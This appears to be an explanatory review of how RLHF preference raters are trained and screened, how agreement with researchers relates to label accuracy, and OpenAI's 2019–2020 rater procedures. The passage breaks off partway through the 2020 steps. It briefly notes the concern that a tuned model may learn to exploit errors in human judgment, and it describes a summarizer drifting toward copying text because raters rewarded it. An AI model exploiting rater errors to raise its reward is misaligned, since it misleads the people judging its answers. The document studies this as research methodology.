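# Training the Raters Who Produce Preference Data for Language Models: Disclosed Practice and Measured Effects

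## How preference labels are made and how raters are prepared

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it further, partly by having people read two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Each record is called a preference label. The people paid to make these labels are raters, also called labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers in the literature.

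Raters usually get some preparation, such as guidelines, practice items, a test, and later feedback on their work. The effect of this preparation is much less clear. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed the methods dataset builders use to keep labels reliable and noted that only a few studies have thoroughly investigated how those methods affect quality. Training may reduce raters' mistakes, but it may also teach them to answer as the researchers would, including where the researchers are wrong.

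### From a prompt to a tuned model

In an invented example, a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Answer A is an elegant paragraph about light crossing 150 million kilometres of empty space, but it gives the travel time as about eight seconds. Answer B is a single plain sentence that gives the time as about eight minutes and twenty seconds. Answer B is right, since light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second and takes about 500 seconds to cover that distance. But Answer A is nicer to read, and a hurried rater who half remembers "eight something" could easily miss the error.

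In the standard setup, the model in training produces two answers to the same prompt. The rater sees them side by side and picks one, often using a scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on the subject, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. Even when raters use the eight-point scale, developers have typically reduced each rating to which answer the rater preferred before training on it.

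Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, represent each comparison as a prompt, two responses, and a label that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. This record omits the rater's reasons, so a rater who chose the second response because it was correct and one who chose it because it was short leave the same record. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

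Developers go to this trouble because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the method as a way around that problem: people judge examples, and a second model learns the formula from their judgments. This second model is the reward model. It gives every answer a score, and in the traditional version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

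probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for B gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tunes the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step before the reward model is trained, which is deciding how to combine the votes when several raters judge the same pair. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the labeled pairs.

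One careless preference for a confident but incorrect answer does little harm, but if raters make this choice habitually, the reward model will learn to score confident prose above correct prose. It will apply that preference even to prompts no rater saw, and the tuned model will produce more confident prose as a result. Kaufmann and colleagues list the possibility that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgment among the open concerns about this training method.

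### The usual steps of onboarding

Onboarding covers everything between recruitment and paid production labeling. It starts from the guidelines, which define what counts as a better answer and which criterion takes precedence when two conflict. When a developer buys labels from a vendor, the two agree on the guidelines beforehand, and Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Crowdsourcing projects often fit their guidelines on the labeling screen.

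In a guideline walkthrough, someone from the project goes through the document with the new raters and answers questions, to cover whatever the text leaves out. People who write guidelines apply them with background knowledge that isn't in the text, and Klie and colleagues warn that when project managers run the pilot study themselves, this knowledge may not carry over to ordinary raters. Raters' questions also show the writers where the document is unclear or wrong.

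Worked examples give pairs together with the project's answer and the reasons for it. The sunlight pair would make a good example because "accuracy outranks style" is easy to agree with, but raters only see what the rule asks them to give up when the accurate answer is the dull one.

The new raters then all label the same practice batch and learn where their choices differed from the researchers' and why. A rater who hears only that B was the right choice may conclude, for example, that short answers are better. Practice also covers the early period when raters are still unsure. Klie and colleagues note that people become surer with time, so their early labels may not be consistent with their later ones. Lambert's sketch of a six-week vendor contract includes a similar period on a larger scale, in which the first weeks go to calibration and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the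 early batches.

Many projects set a pass mark at this point. Passing a test built from examples in the guidelines shows that the candidate has read them. Items that aren't in the guidelines are harder, and show whether the candidate can apply the rules to new cases.

Once production begins, the project mixes in gold items, which look like ordinary work but have a reference answer fixed in advance. They are meant to reveal carelessness and rater drift, a slow change in the criteria a rater applies. Experts usually supply the reference answers. Comparing each rater with the majority is cheaper, but it penalizes a rater who spots an error that most colleagues miss.

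Raters get continuing feedback based on these checks. If a rater misses too many gold items, the project can retrain that person, send the batch back for relabeling, or remove the rater. Strong performers may get a bonus or harder work, such as checking other people's labels. Sometimes the guidelines are at fault, and if the project revises them, labels from before and after the revision may follow different rules.

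Few projects document all of this. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that report most of the steps, including guidelines with examples, screening tests, feedback from expert raters and gold labels. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and found few mentions of rater training or pilot studies. Some of those teams may have trained their raters without reporting it.

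### Training is not screening

Training changes how a person labels, while screening changes who does the labeling. Most projects do both in the same few days, often with the same items, and report one combined result.

*Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), a project in which raters marked the parts of a document that a summary draws on, combined selection with training. Candidates first went through two open qualification rounds. Those the team selected then watched a 20-minute video, labeled further trial items and received the researchers' comments after each round. Fifteen people began this training and eleven completed it successfully. If, hypothetically, the four who dropped out had matched the researchers on 50% of items and the eleven who stayed had matched them on 75%, the group average would rise from 68% to 75% when the four left, even though no rater had improved.

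*Intentonomy* (2020), which describes an image-labeling dataset, states that its qualification test served both to select workers and to familiarize them with the task. Combining selection and training in one test is sensible on a budget, but it is a poor way to find out whether training works. That would require scores for the same people before and after training, and ideally a comparable group who got none.

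### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. If one set belongs to a rater and the other to the developer's researchers, the figure is researcher agreement. If both belong to raters, it is inter-rater agreement. The trouble with either figure is that two people tossing coins will match on half of all two-way choices, so the useful part of the scale starts at 50%. The usual correction is:

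chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 then means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a rater matches the researchers on 77% of two-way choices, and chance agreement is 50%, the score is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.54.

One way to picture 0.54 is a rater who knows the researchers' answer on 54% of the items and guesses on the other 46%. Half the guesses are right, which adds 23 points and brings the total to 77%. Cai and Li's model of inattentive users has a similar parameter, which runs from 0 for someone choosing at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. But a rater can also reach 77% without guessing, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

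Chance agreement can also differ from 50%. In Cohen's kappa, a widely used version of the formula for two raters, it depends on how often each rater uses each label. If both choose the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items, and the same 77% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.28.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows this with real data. Two of its authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons, for a kappa of 0.58, and on 60% of the summaries, for a kappa of 0.21. With 50 items per task, each percentage could be off by more than ten points. Two automatic judges agreed on 84% of a larger set of helpfulness comparisons, a higher rate than the two humans, but their kappa was lower, at 0.44. Those two figures imply that the judges would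 have agreed on roughly 70% of the comparisons by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also handles more than two raters, missing labels, and ordered scales, where labels that are close together count as a smaller disagreement than labels that are far apart.

Agreement figures from different projects can't be compared without checking what each project counts as a match. In one of their comparisons, Whitehouse and colleagues count two ratings on a five-point scale as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point, which is much easier to achieve than picking the same winner. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections didn't report inter-rater agreement. Agreement is necessary for good labels, but even high agreement isn't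 sufficient.

### Three standards for a correct label

Whether a label is correct depends on the standard used to judge it, and people who write about label quality do not all use the same standard.

Comparisons are simplest to label when the answers differ in factual accuracy. In the sunlight comparison, anyone with a calculator can confirm that B is better. Raters can also check whether an answer follows an explicit instruction, as in Lambert's example of a prompt for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. But many comparisons can't be settled by this kind of check. If A had also given the correct time, raters could not use the facts to decide which answer is better.

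The developer's policy is what the guidelines require, or what the people who wrote them would decide in a case the guidelines do not cover. A policy that puts accuracy first also favors B. But a developer might collect labels on tone alone and leave fact-checking to another team. Under that policy, A is the correct label, and the rater who chose B for its accuracy made an error.

Users' own preferences are a different standard. A person who asks about sunlight out of curiosity may well pick A, and may keep preferring it until someone points out the mistake. Anyone who adopts this standard therefore has to decide whether to count the choices users make or the ones they would make if they knew the facts. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but concede that nobody can check users the way a project checks hired raters, because a platform does not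 control what users ask and cannot insert gold items among their questions.

Coyne makes a similar division based on what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or hold a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. On his account, the raters' role determines which checks make sense. Gold labels from the designers suit raters who stand in for the designers. High inter-rater agreement is a reasonable goal when raters are converging on a fact or a policy, but not when they represent a public that disagrees.

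The meaning of "accuracy" also differs between these standards. Klie and colleagues call annotations accurate if they adhere to the guidelines and the desired outcome, which is close to the policy standard. A project's annotations can fully meet that definition under guidelines that reward answer A.

### Human labels in 2026

Raters are no longer the only source of this feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes two alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an external check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the preference.

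Human labels remain in use beside both. NVIDIA publishes more detail than most developers, and its recent recipes keep a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 50,000 of them from two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company switched to a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring, saying that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models. It trained this model on HelpSteer3, which came from an organized annotation project, along with votes by users of the public comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture.

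The companies behind the best-known models disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, along with user feedback and synthetic data, but doesn't give the share of preference data that came from people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they do it. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models unknown.

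AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labeled pair at about $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness pair at about one cent, then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the data each budget would buy. At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data always matched or beat human data. At $13,000, human helpfulness data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but human summarization data never beat the best synthetic result. An automatic judge scored all the results. The $1.30 figure is an estimate from one earlier project and covers only raters' labor, not the time researchers spend on guidelines and feedback. One widely used human dataset also did substantially worse than another, even after the team removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

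## What agreement with researchers can and cannot show about accuracy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They measured what they called "labeler accuracy" by how often a rater preferred the same summary as they did, which was 77% of the time on the comparisons with the most researcher labels. To estimate the accuracy of the labels from this agreement rate, one would also need to know how often the researchers were right and whether raters and researchers tended to be wrong about the same items.

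### If the errors are independent

Take two-way items that have a correct answer, like the sunlight comparison. Researchers choose correctly with probability r and a rater with probability a. Suppose also that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The two labels match when both are right, which has probability ar, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − r), since there is only one wrong answer to choose. So:

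agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the same expression for the overlap to expect by chance when two observers classify the same images. Solving it for the rater's accuracy gives:

a = (agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

If the researchers are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement implies a rater accuracy of a = 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. This is much higher than the agreement rate because most of the mismatches are the researchers' mistakes. But the estimate depends heavily on r, the researchers' accuracy. If they are right 90% of the time, the same agreement implies a rater accuracy of 84%, and if they are always right, it implies 77%. If r is between 50% and 77%, the formula gives a rater accuracy above 100%, so the errors can't have been independent.

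How often researchers are right is unknown in practice, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to calculate an upper limit. The method assumes that one person being right about an item doesn't make another person less likely to be right about it. The rate at which two people are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Since they agree whenever both are right, two equally accurate people can't be right more often than the square root of their agreement rate. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so if they were equally accurate, the upper limit on their accuracy is about 85%. Their agreement gives no useful lower limit, because two researchers with the same mistaken idea of a good summary would always agree.

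### If raters and researchers make the same mistakes

The assumption that raters and researchers make independent errors is probably false. A well-written paragraph with a wrong number in it can fool both. Geirhos and colleagues showed people images for a fifth of a second and found that they got the same images wrong much more often than would be expected by chance. Neural networks trained on the same image collection were even more consistent with each other, although they were less accurate than the people.

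OpenAI's data may show something similar. Where enough raters had labeled the same comparisons, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater's mismatches had fallen at random, agreement would have reached about 81%. So the raters seem to have disagreed with the researchers on the same comparisons. The raters may have shared a mistake, the researchers may have been wrong, or those comparisons may just have been close.

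Without independence, the calculation needs one more quantity, the share of items that both parties get wrong, written here as s. The share both get right is then a + r − 1 + s. Adding the two gives agreement = a + r − 1 + 2s, or:

a = agreement + (1 − r) − 2s

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains the same identity for a model checked against other models. The rate of shared errors, s, must be between 0 and the researchers' own error rate of 0.20. The rater's accuracy is 0.77 + 0.20 = 0.97 if s = 0, and 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57 if s = 0.20.

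*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) provides another way to derive the lower limit. Two observers whose accuracies differ by d can agree on at most 1 − d of the items. If they agree on 77%, their accuracies differ by at most 23 points, so if one is 80% accurate, the other is at least 57% accurate.

The table shows 100 items under four assumptions. In every row the researchers are right on 80 items and the rater agrees with them on 77.

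| Researchers' mistakes that the rater repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Only the rater right | Only the researchers right | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 97% |
| One in twenty (independent errors) | 76 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 95% |
| Half | 67 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 77% |
| All | 57 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 57% |

A rater who repeats half of the researchers' mistakes has an accuracy equal to their agreement with the researchers. Agreement understates accuracy if the rater repeats fewer than half of the mistakes and overstates it if they repeat more. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of answer options. Agreement with a reference is a lower bound on accuracy if, on the items the reference gets wrong, a rater is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has not seen the researchers'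 answers, but much less so for someone who has just spent a week learning them.

Medical researchers often face this problem because they have to judge new tests against older, imperfect ones. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, errors that are independent of the reference's commonly make a method look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a reference test detects half of the people who have the disease and a new test detects 80% of them. Scored against the reference, the new test still appears to detect 80% if the two tests miss people independently. If they tend to detect the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

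*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two corrections for errors in the reference test, both of which require that test's error rates. Stiennon and colleagues had no such rates for their own judgments, because they used those judgments as the reference.

### What training does to the two figures

Suppose the researchers are right on 80% of items and a new rater, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right on 85%. They agree on 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of items. In every 100 items they disagree on 29, and the rater is right on 17 of those and the researchers on 12.

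The project then trains this rater to copy the researchers perfectly, which raises agreement from 71% to 100%. The rater gains the 12 correct answers that only the researchers had but loses the 17 that only the rater had, so accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. Anyone who treated agreement with the researchers as accuracy would wrongly conclude that accuracy had risen by 29 points.

A more stubborn rater might listen to the researchers' reasons, accept the 12 good corrections and reject the other 17. This rater would be 97% accurate but would agree with the researchers only 83% of the time. A project that ranks raters by their agreement with researchers would place this rater below one who copied the researchers' answers.

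Accuracy can also easily rise with agreement. Suppose the researchers are right 95% of the time, and a new rater who doesn't know Reddit's abbreviations is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they initially agree 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. Feedback that explains the abbreviations might raise the rater's accuracy to 85%, which would raise agreement to about 82% if the remaining errors are still independent. Even copying the researchers' answers would help here, since it would raise the rater's accuracy to 95%.

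A rater who learns to copy the researchers' judgments perfectly becomes as accurate as they are, so copying improves the rater's accuracy only if the researchers were more accurate to begin with. Whether they were will probably vary by topic within a single project. A former nurse may have a lot to learn from the researchers about following the guidelines, but very little about which of two medical answers is dangerous. Agreement with the researchers could rise in both cases, so a rise alone doesn't show that the rater became more accurate.

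### When researchers discuss their disagreements

OpenAI's researchers often disagreed with each other when comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model trained by reinforcement learning. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest, which were between a summary written by a person and one from a model not yet trained on preferences. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

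The 95% figure does not establish how accurate the researchers are when they think hard. They don't report how many comparisons they discussed, how they chose them, or how often they had agreed on those comparisons beforehand. Even with those details, the figure would be consistent with very different explanations.

Suppose two researchers label 100 items that each have a correct answer. They are both right on 65, both wrong on 5, and split on 30, so they agree on 70% and their average accuracy is 80%. They then discuss the 30 splits and settle 25 of them, which raises agreement to 95%. If the researcher who was right always wins the argument, average accuracy rises to 92.5%. If the more senior one always wins, and seniority is unrelated to being right, accuracy stays at about 80%. If the one who was wrong is always more persuasive, it falls to 67.5%. In all three cases, they don't revisit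 the 5 items they both got wrong, because they discuss only the items they disagree on.

Discussion can correct mistakes. If one researcher notices that a summary has mixed up two people, she can settle the matter by pointing to the sentence in the post. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research on this "truth wins" effect, in which a single member can persuade a mistaken majority. The effect occurs when the group shares a way of demonstrating that an answer is correct, and the strength of the argument persuades people more than the speaker's confidence does.

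People can come to agree without becoming more accurate. In an estimation experiment in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, estimates within each group became strongly correlated after discussion. The group's consensus answer was better than the participant's own first guess for 96 of 147 participants. When participants then gave their own estimates, 76 had improved on their first guess and 71 had not. This last measurement is the closest to a rater's situation, since raters go back to labeling alone. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers but did not make the final scores more reliable.

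Wider findings on social influence also conflict. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* lists studies in which social influence improved judgment and others in which it produced bias and herding. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that good deliberation depends on the participants and the task.

Comparing summaries involves questions a reader can check, such as whether a summary contradicts the post, and matters of taste, such as how much detail justifies an extra ten words. The discussions at OpenAI probably corrected some mistakes and settled some matters of taste, but nobody can tell from the 95% figure how much they did of each. Training by feedback is also more one-sided than a discussion between colleagues, because usually only the rater is expected to change an answer.

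### Researchers' judgment as the standard

If a label's purpose is to express the developer's policy, then agreement with researchers is the right target, and it is fair to call it accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, defined their task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons themselves. The discussion above assumes instead that a correct answer exists apart from what the researchers think.

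There is a practical reason to define accuracy as agreement with researchers. Somebody has to decide how to trade length against coverage, a decision Stiennon and colleagues call arbitrary, and if each rater decides separately, the reward model learns a blend of policies that nobody chose. Their guidelines listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of weight, but gave no firm rules for trading them off and told raters they would learn this through practice and feedback. Comparing a rater's labels with the researchers' is the obvious way to find out whether the rater has learned the unwritten part of the policy. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Checking the raters only against each other could have missed this, since they might all have shared the same misunderstanding of the task.

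The defence works for the policy standard, except that researchers can misapply the policy too. Suppose the policy puts accuracy first, and a tired researcher who also half remembers "eight something" picks the elegant answer about sunlight. That label violates the developer's policy, and so does the label of a rater who copies it. When two researchers disagree about a case with a clear answer under the policy, one of them has misapplied it. So r is below 1 on this standard as well, and the earlier arithmetic still holds if "right" means "what the policy requires". The proper target is what the researchers would decide on reflection, and a single researcher's label is only a rough guide to that.

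Agreement with researchers does not by itself show that raters are accurate on questions of fact, because a developer does not decide what is true. The researchers' labels are evidence on such questions only to the extent that the researchers know the answers.

Agreement with researchers is also weak evidence that labels reflect users' preferences. If users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, as Cai and Li argue, that is as much a reason to doubt researchers' judgments as hired raters'. For example, if users of a coding assistant want terse answers and the researchers like explanations, training will raise raters' agreement with the researchers but move the labels away from what users want.

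Stiennon and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but they write that researcher labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they say, people from the groups that the technology affects should help define good behavior and work as raters. A general-purpose assistant seems to involve such tasks, since it answers questions about politics, medicine and grief.

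Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, object to using researchers' labels as the baseline even for summaries. They argue that machine summaries may come to shape how people see the world, so it matters whose labels are used. They also doubt that researchers are good enough at the task, because researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time in the earlier OpenAI project and 73% in the later one. They advise caution about the 95%, citing psychological research on conformity dating back to Muzafer Sherif in 1936.

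They would replace the researchers with handpicked experts, using specialists for technical texts and language experts for the rest. The experts would get the same training as ordinary raters. Once the experts agreed with each other often enough, their labels would become the baseline.

This would probably help where researchers lack knowledge of the subject. But Hagendorff and Fabi offer no data on how well it works, and they test the experts with another agreement threshold. Experts who have trained together on the same criteria can pass it by making the same mistakes, just as researchers can.

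### Comparisons without a correct answer

Some critics doubt that there is anything for the baseline to be right about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, state that preference data typically have no "true label", because people can legitimately prefer different answers. In their model a rater pays attention to a share η of the items and guesses on the rest. When paying attention, the rater prefers the first response with probability p, and an expert who checks the work prefers it with probability q. They agree with probability:

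agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Suppose the public splits 60–40 over a pair of answers, and the rater and the expert are both ordinary members of that public. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 52% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. The attentive rater has done nothing wrong, but an expert would have to check a great many items to tell the two raters apart.

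Liu and colleagues used four real datasets to estimate how many items an expert would have to check to judge one rater, under assumptions that favored the expert. On three of the datasets, a reasonably reliable judgment took between 100 and 500 items. They add that a company that can pay experts to check that many items could have them do the labeling instead, but would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

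The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because one answer was clearly better in most of its pairs. The claim that there is "no true label" is therefore too broad if it applies to every comparison. The sunlight pair has a correct label however the public votes. Still, the claim shows that low agreement can come from divided opinion as well as bad work.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between random variation, which occurs in any human coding, and systematic disagreement, which depends on the material or on who is labeling it. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study in which disagreement among experts, as well as among crowdworkers, reflected real uncertainty in the subject. Training raises agreement with researchers whether it removes slips of attention or systematic disagreement. Removing slips improves labels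 by any standard, but removing systematic disagreement helps a developer who wants one policy and not one who wants the labels to represent a divided public.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving each rater some items twice and checking whether the answers match, instead of comparing them with an expert's. This avoids the problem of differences of opinion because each rater is compared only with themselves. However, it measures attention and stability, not whether the answers are correct. A rater who always picked the longer response would get a perfect score, as would one who had learned to repeat the researchers' mistakes.

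## OpenAI's published procedures, 2019 to 2022

In three papers from 2019, 2020 and 2022, OpenAI described how it prepared raters. In the 2019 project, raters rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were poor. OpenAI then changed how it trained raters and measured agreement again, so the papers allow a rough comparison of the old and new procedures.

The papers used older models, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI may prepare its raters very differently today. Its GPT-5.5 system card mentions human trainers, but the mention doesn't show how the company prepares them.

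### Short instructions and consensus answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a rater picked the best of four outputs.

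OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and gave it very short instructions. The written guidance on Reddit summaries was little more than that a good summary is useful, states the post's important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the post.

The researchers filled some of the gaps with examples. Raters on the continuation tasks learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, and Ziegler and colleagues point out that the written instructions therefore don't completely define the task. Elsewhere they say they gave Scale about 100 examples.

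Scale handled the training and quality control. It taught the task to a small group of raters it trusted and had them label many outputs from the untuned model. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale kept it as a benchmark, in effect a gold item. It mixed the benchmarks into its freelancers' ordinary work and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. The share of benchmark items a freelancer received depended partly on that estimate, and Scale removed freelancers who did badly. Sometimes it also checked the work against a few labels from the researchers.

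The reference answers therefore came mostly from Scale's trusted raters. If those raters misread the task, a freelancer who misread it the same way would pass. Keeping only the items they agreed on favors easy items, so a freelancer could do well on the benchmarks and badly on close calls. The benchmarks all came from the untuned model, so they stopped resembling the rest of the work once tuning changed the model's style.

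Scale also had to work fast because OpenAI was tuning the model while the labels came in, an arrangement known as online data collection. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the typical wait for a label at about 30 minutes. By the time Scale spotted a careless rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

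They later had two researchers label 100 comparisons that five raters had each already labeled. The paper's main text reports that the researchers agreed with the raters 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. Random picks from the four options would match 25% of the time, and the researchers matched each other about 60% of the time.

A table in the paper's appendix contradicts this. It gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which raters agreed with each other, and 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries as the rates of researcher agreement. Someone may have copied the wrong row into the main text, but the paper doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

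If the table is right, raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with each other on continuations, but agreed with each other more often on summaries. The first pattern is what one would expect of people who understand a task but make scattered mistakes. The second suggests that the raters shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not. Both gaps are uncertain, though, because the researcher agreement figures have a margin of error of about five points.

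### How the summarizer came to copy

After tuning on 60,000 labels, the summarizer copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although nobody had designed it to.

Accuracy partly explains the copying. The untuned model occasionally copied a sentence, and a copied sentence is usually true. The rest of its writing was unreliable. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset and found only 6 accurate in each. OpenAI had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so a rater with three false paraphrases and one copied passage would reasonably pick the copied passage. The reward model learned to score copying highly, and the language model copied more. The researchers judged most of the tuned model's summaries accurate, 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news.

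This does not explain why raters also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries that came with both datasets. In a majority vote of three raters, the tuned model's summary beat the human one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the source beat the human summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

The researchers thought these choices were wrong because they considered the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI attributed the choices to haste. Raters can easily recognize copied sentences, but to check a paraphrase they have to read the source and think about what it means. The post describes the raters' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." Ziegler and colleagues describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated. They add that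 online collection made quality control harder, and that they failed to detect and penalize the behavior.

Scale's benchmark items probably would not have caught raters who looked only for copied text. The summaries in those items came from the untuned model, and only about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 8% in its news summaries, also appeared in the source. Few items can therefore have included a fully copied summary. In any that did, the copied summary was probably the most accurate of the four, so these raters would have passed.

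The researchers themselves may have been partly wrong about news articles. In the 2020 project, raters whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers suspected a mistake and checked a sample of the ratings. In 20 of 143 cases, a rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human summary on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. After reading the raters' explanations, the researchers generally agreed with them.

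The "summaries" were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the raters had not. In 2019 the project also cut each article to its first 500 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads), so facts from later in the article could have looked invented to raters.

The 2020 results on Reddit posts give the researchers more support. Raters in that project gave poor marks to summaries that just copied from the post, which suggests that the near-unanimous preference for copying in 2019 was a shortcut. However, OpenAI had by then removed the shortest human summaries from the dataset because it found that very short ones were usually poor, so raters were also comparing copied text with better summaries.

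Ziegler and colleagues also suggested asking raters an easier question, such as to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction. Choosing the best of four flawed summaries requires deciding which flaws matter most, which the researchers themselves found hard to do consistently. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

### The 2020 procedure, step by step

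For the next project, OpenAI did much more of the training itself. It hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which gives raters less reason to hurry, although the project set a minimum speed. OpenAI also replaced online collection with large batches of comparisons sent out between training runs.

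Stiennon and colleagues number their steps from 0 to 4. In step 0, the researchers worked to understand the task. They compared many summaries, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed disagreements with those raters. They drafted instructions for a larger group only after this.

The instructions explained what Reddit is, translated its slang, and listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy ranked third, whereas the 2019 Reddit instructions had mentioned only one fault, adding information that wasn't in the post. OpenAI had therefore changed its definition of a good summary as well as its rater training.

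Step 1 was onboarding, in which new raters labeled a shared, paid practice batch. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement for raters once they were working, but not for the same raters before they practiced.

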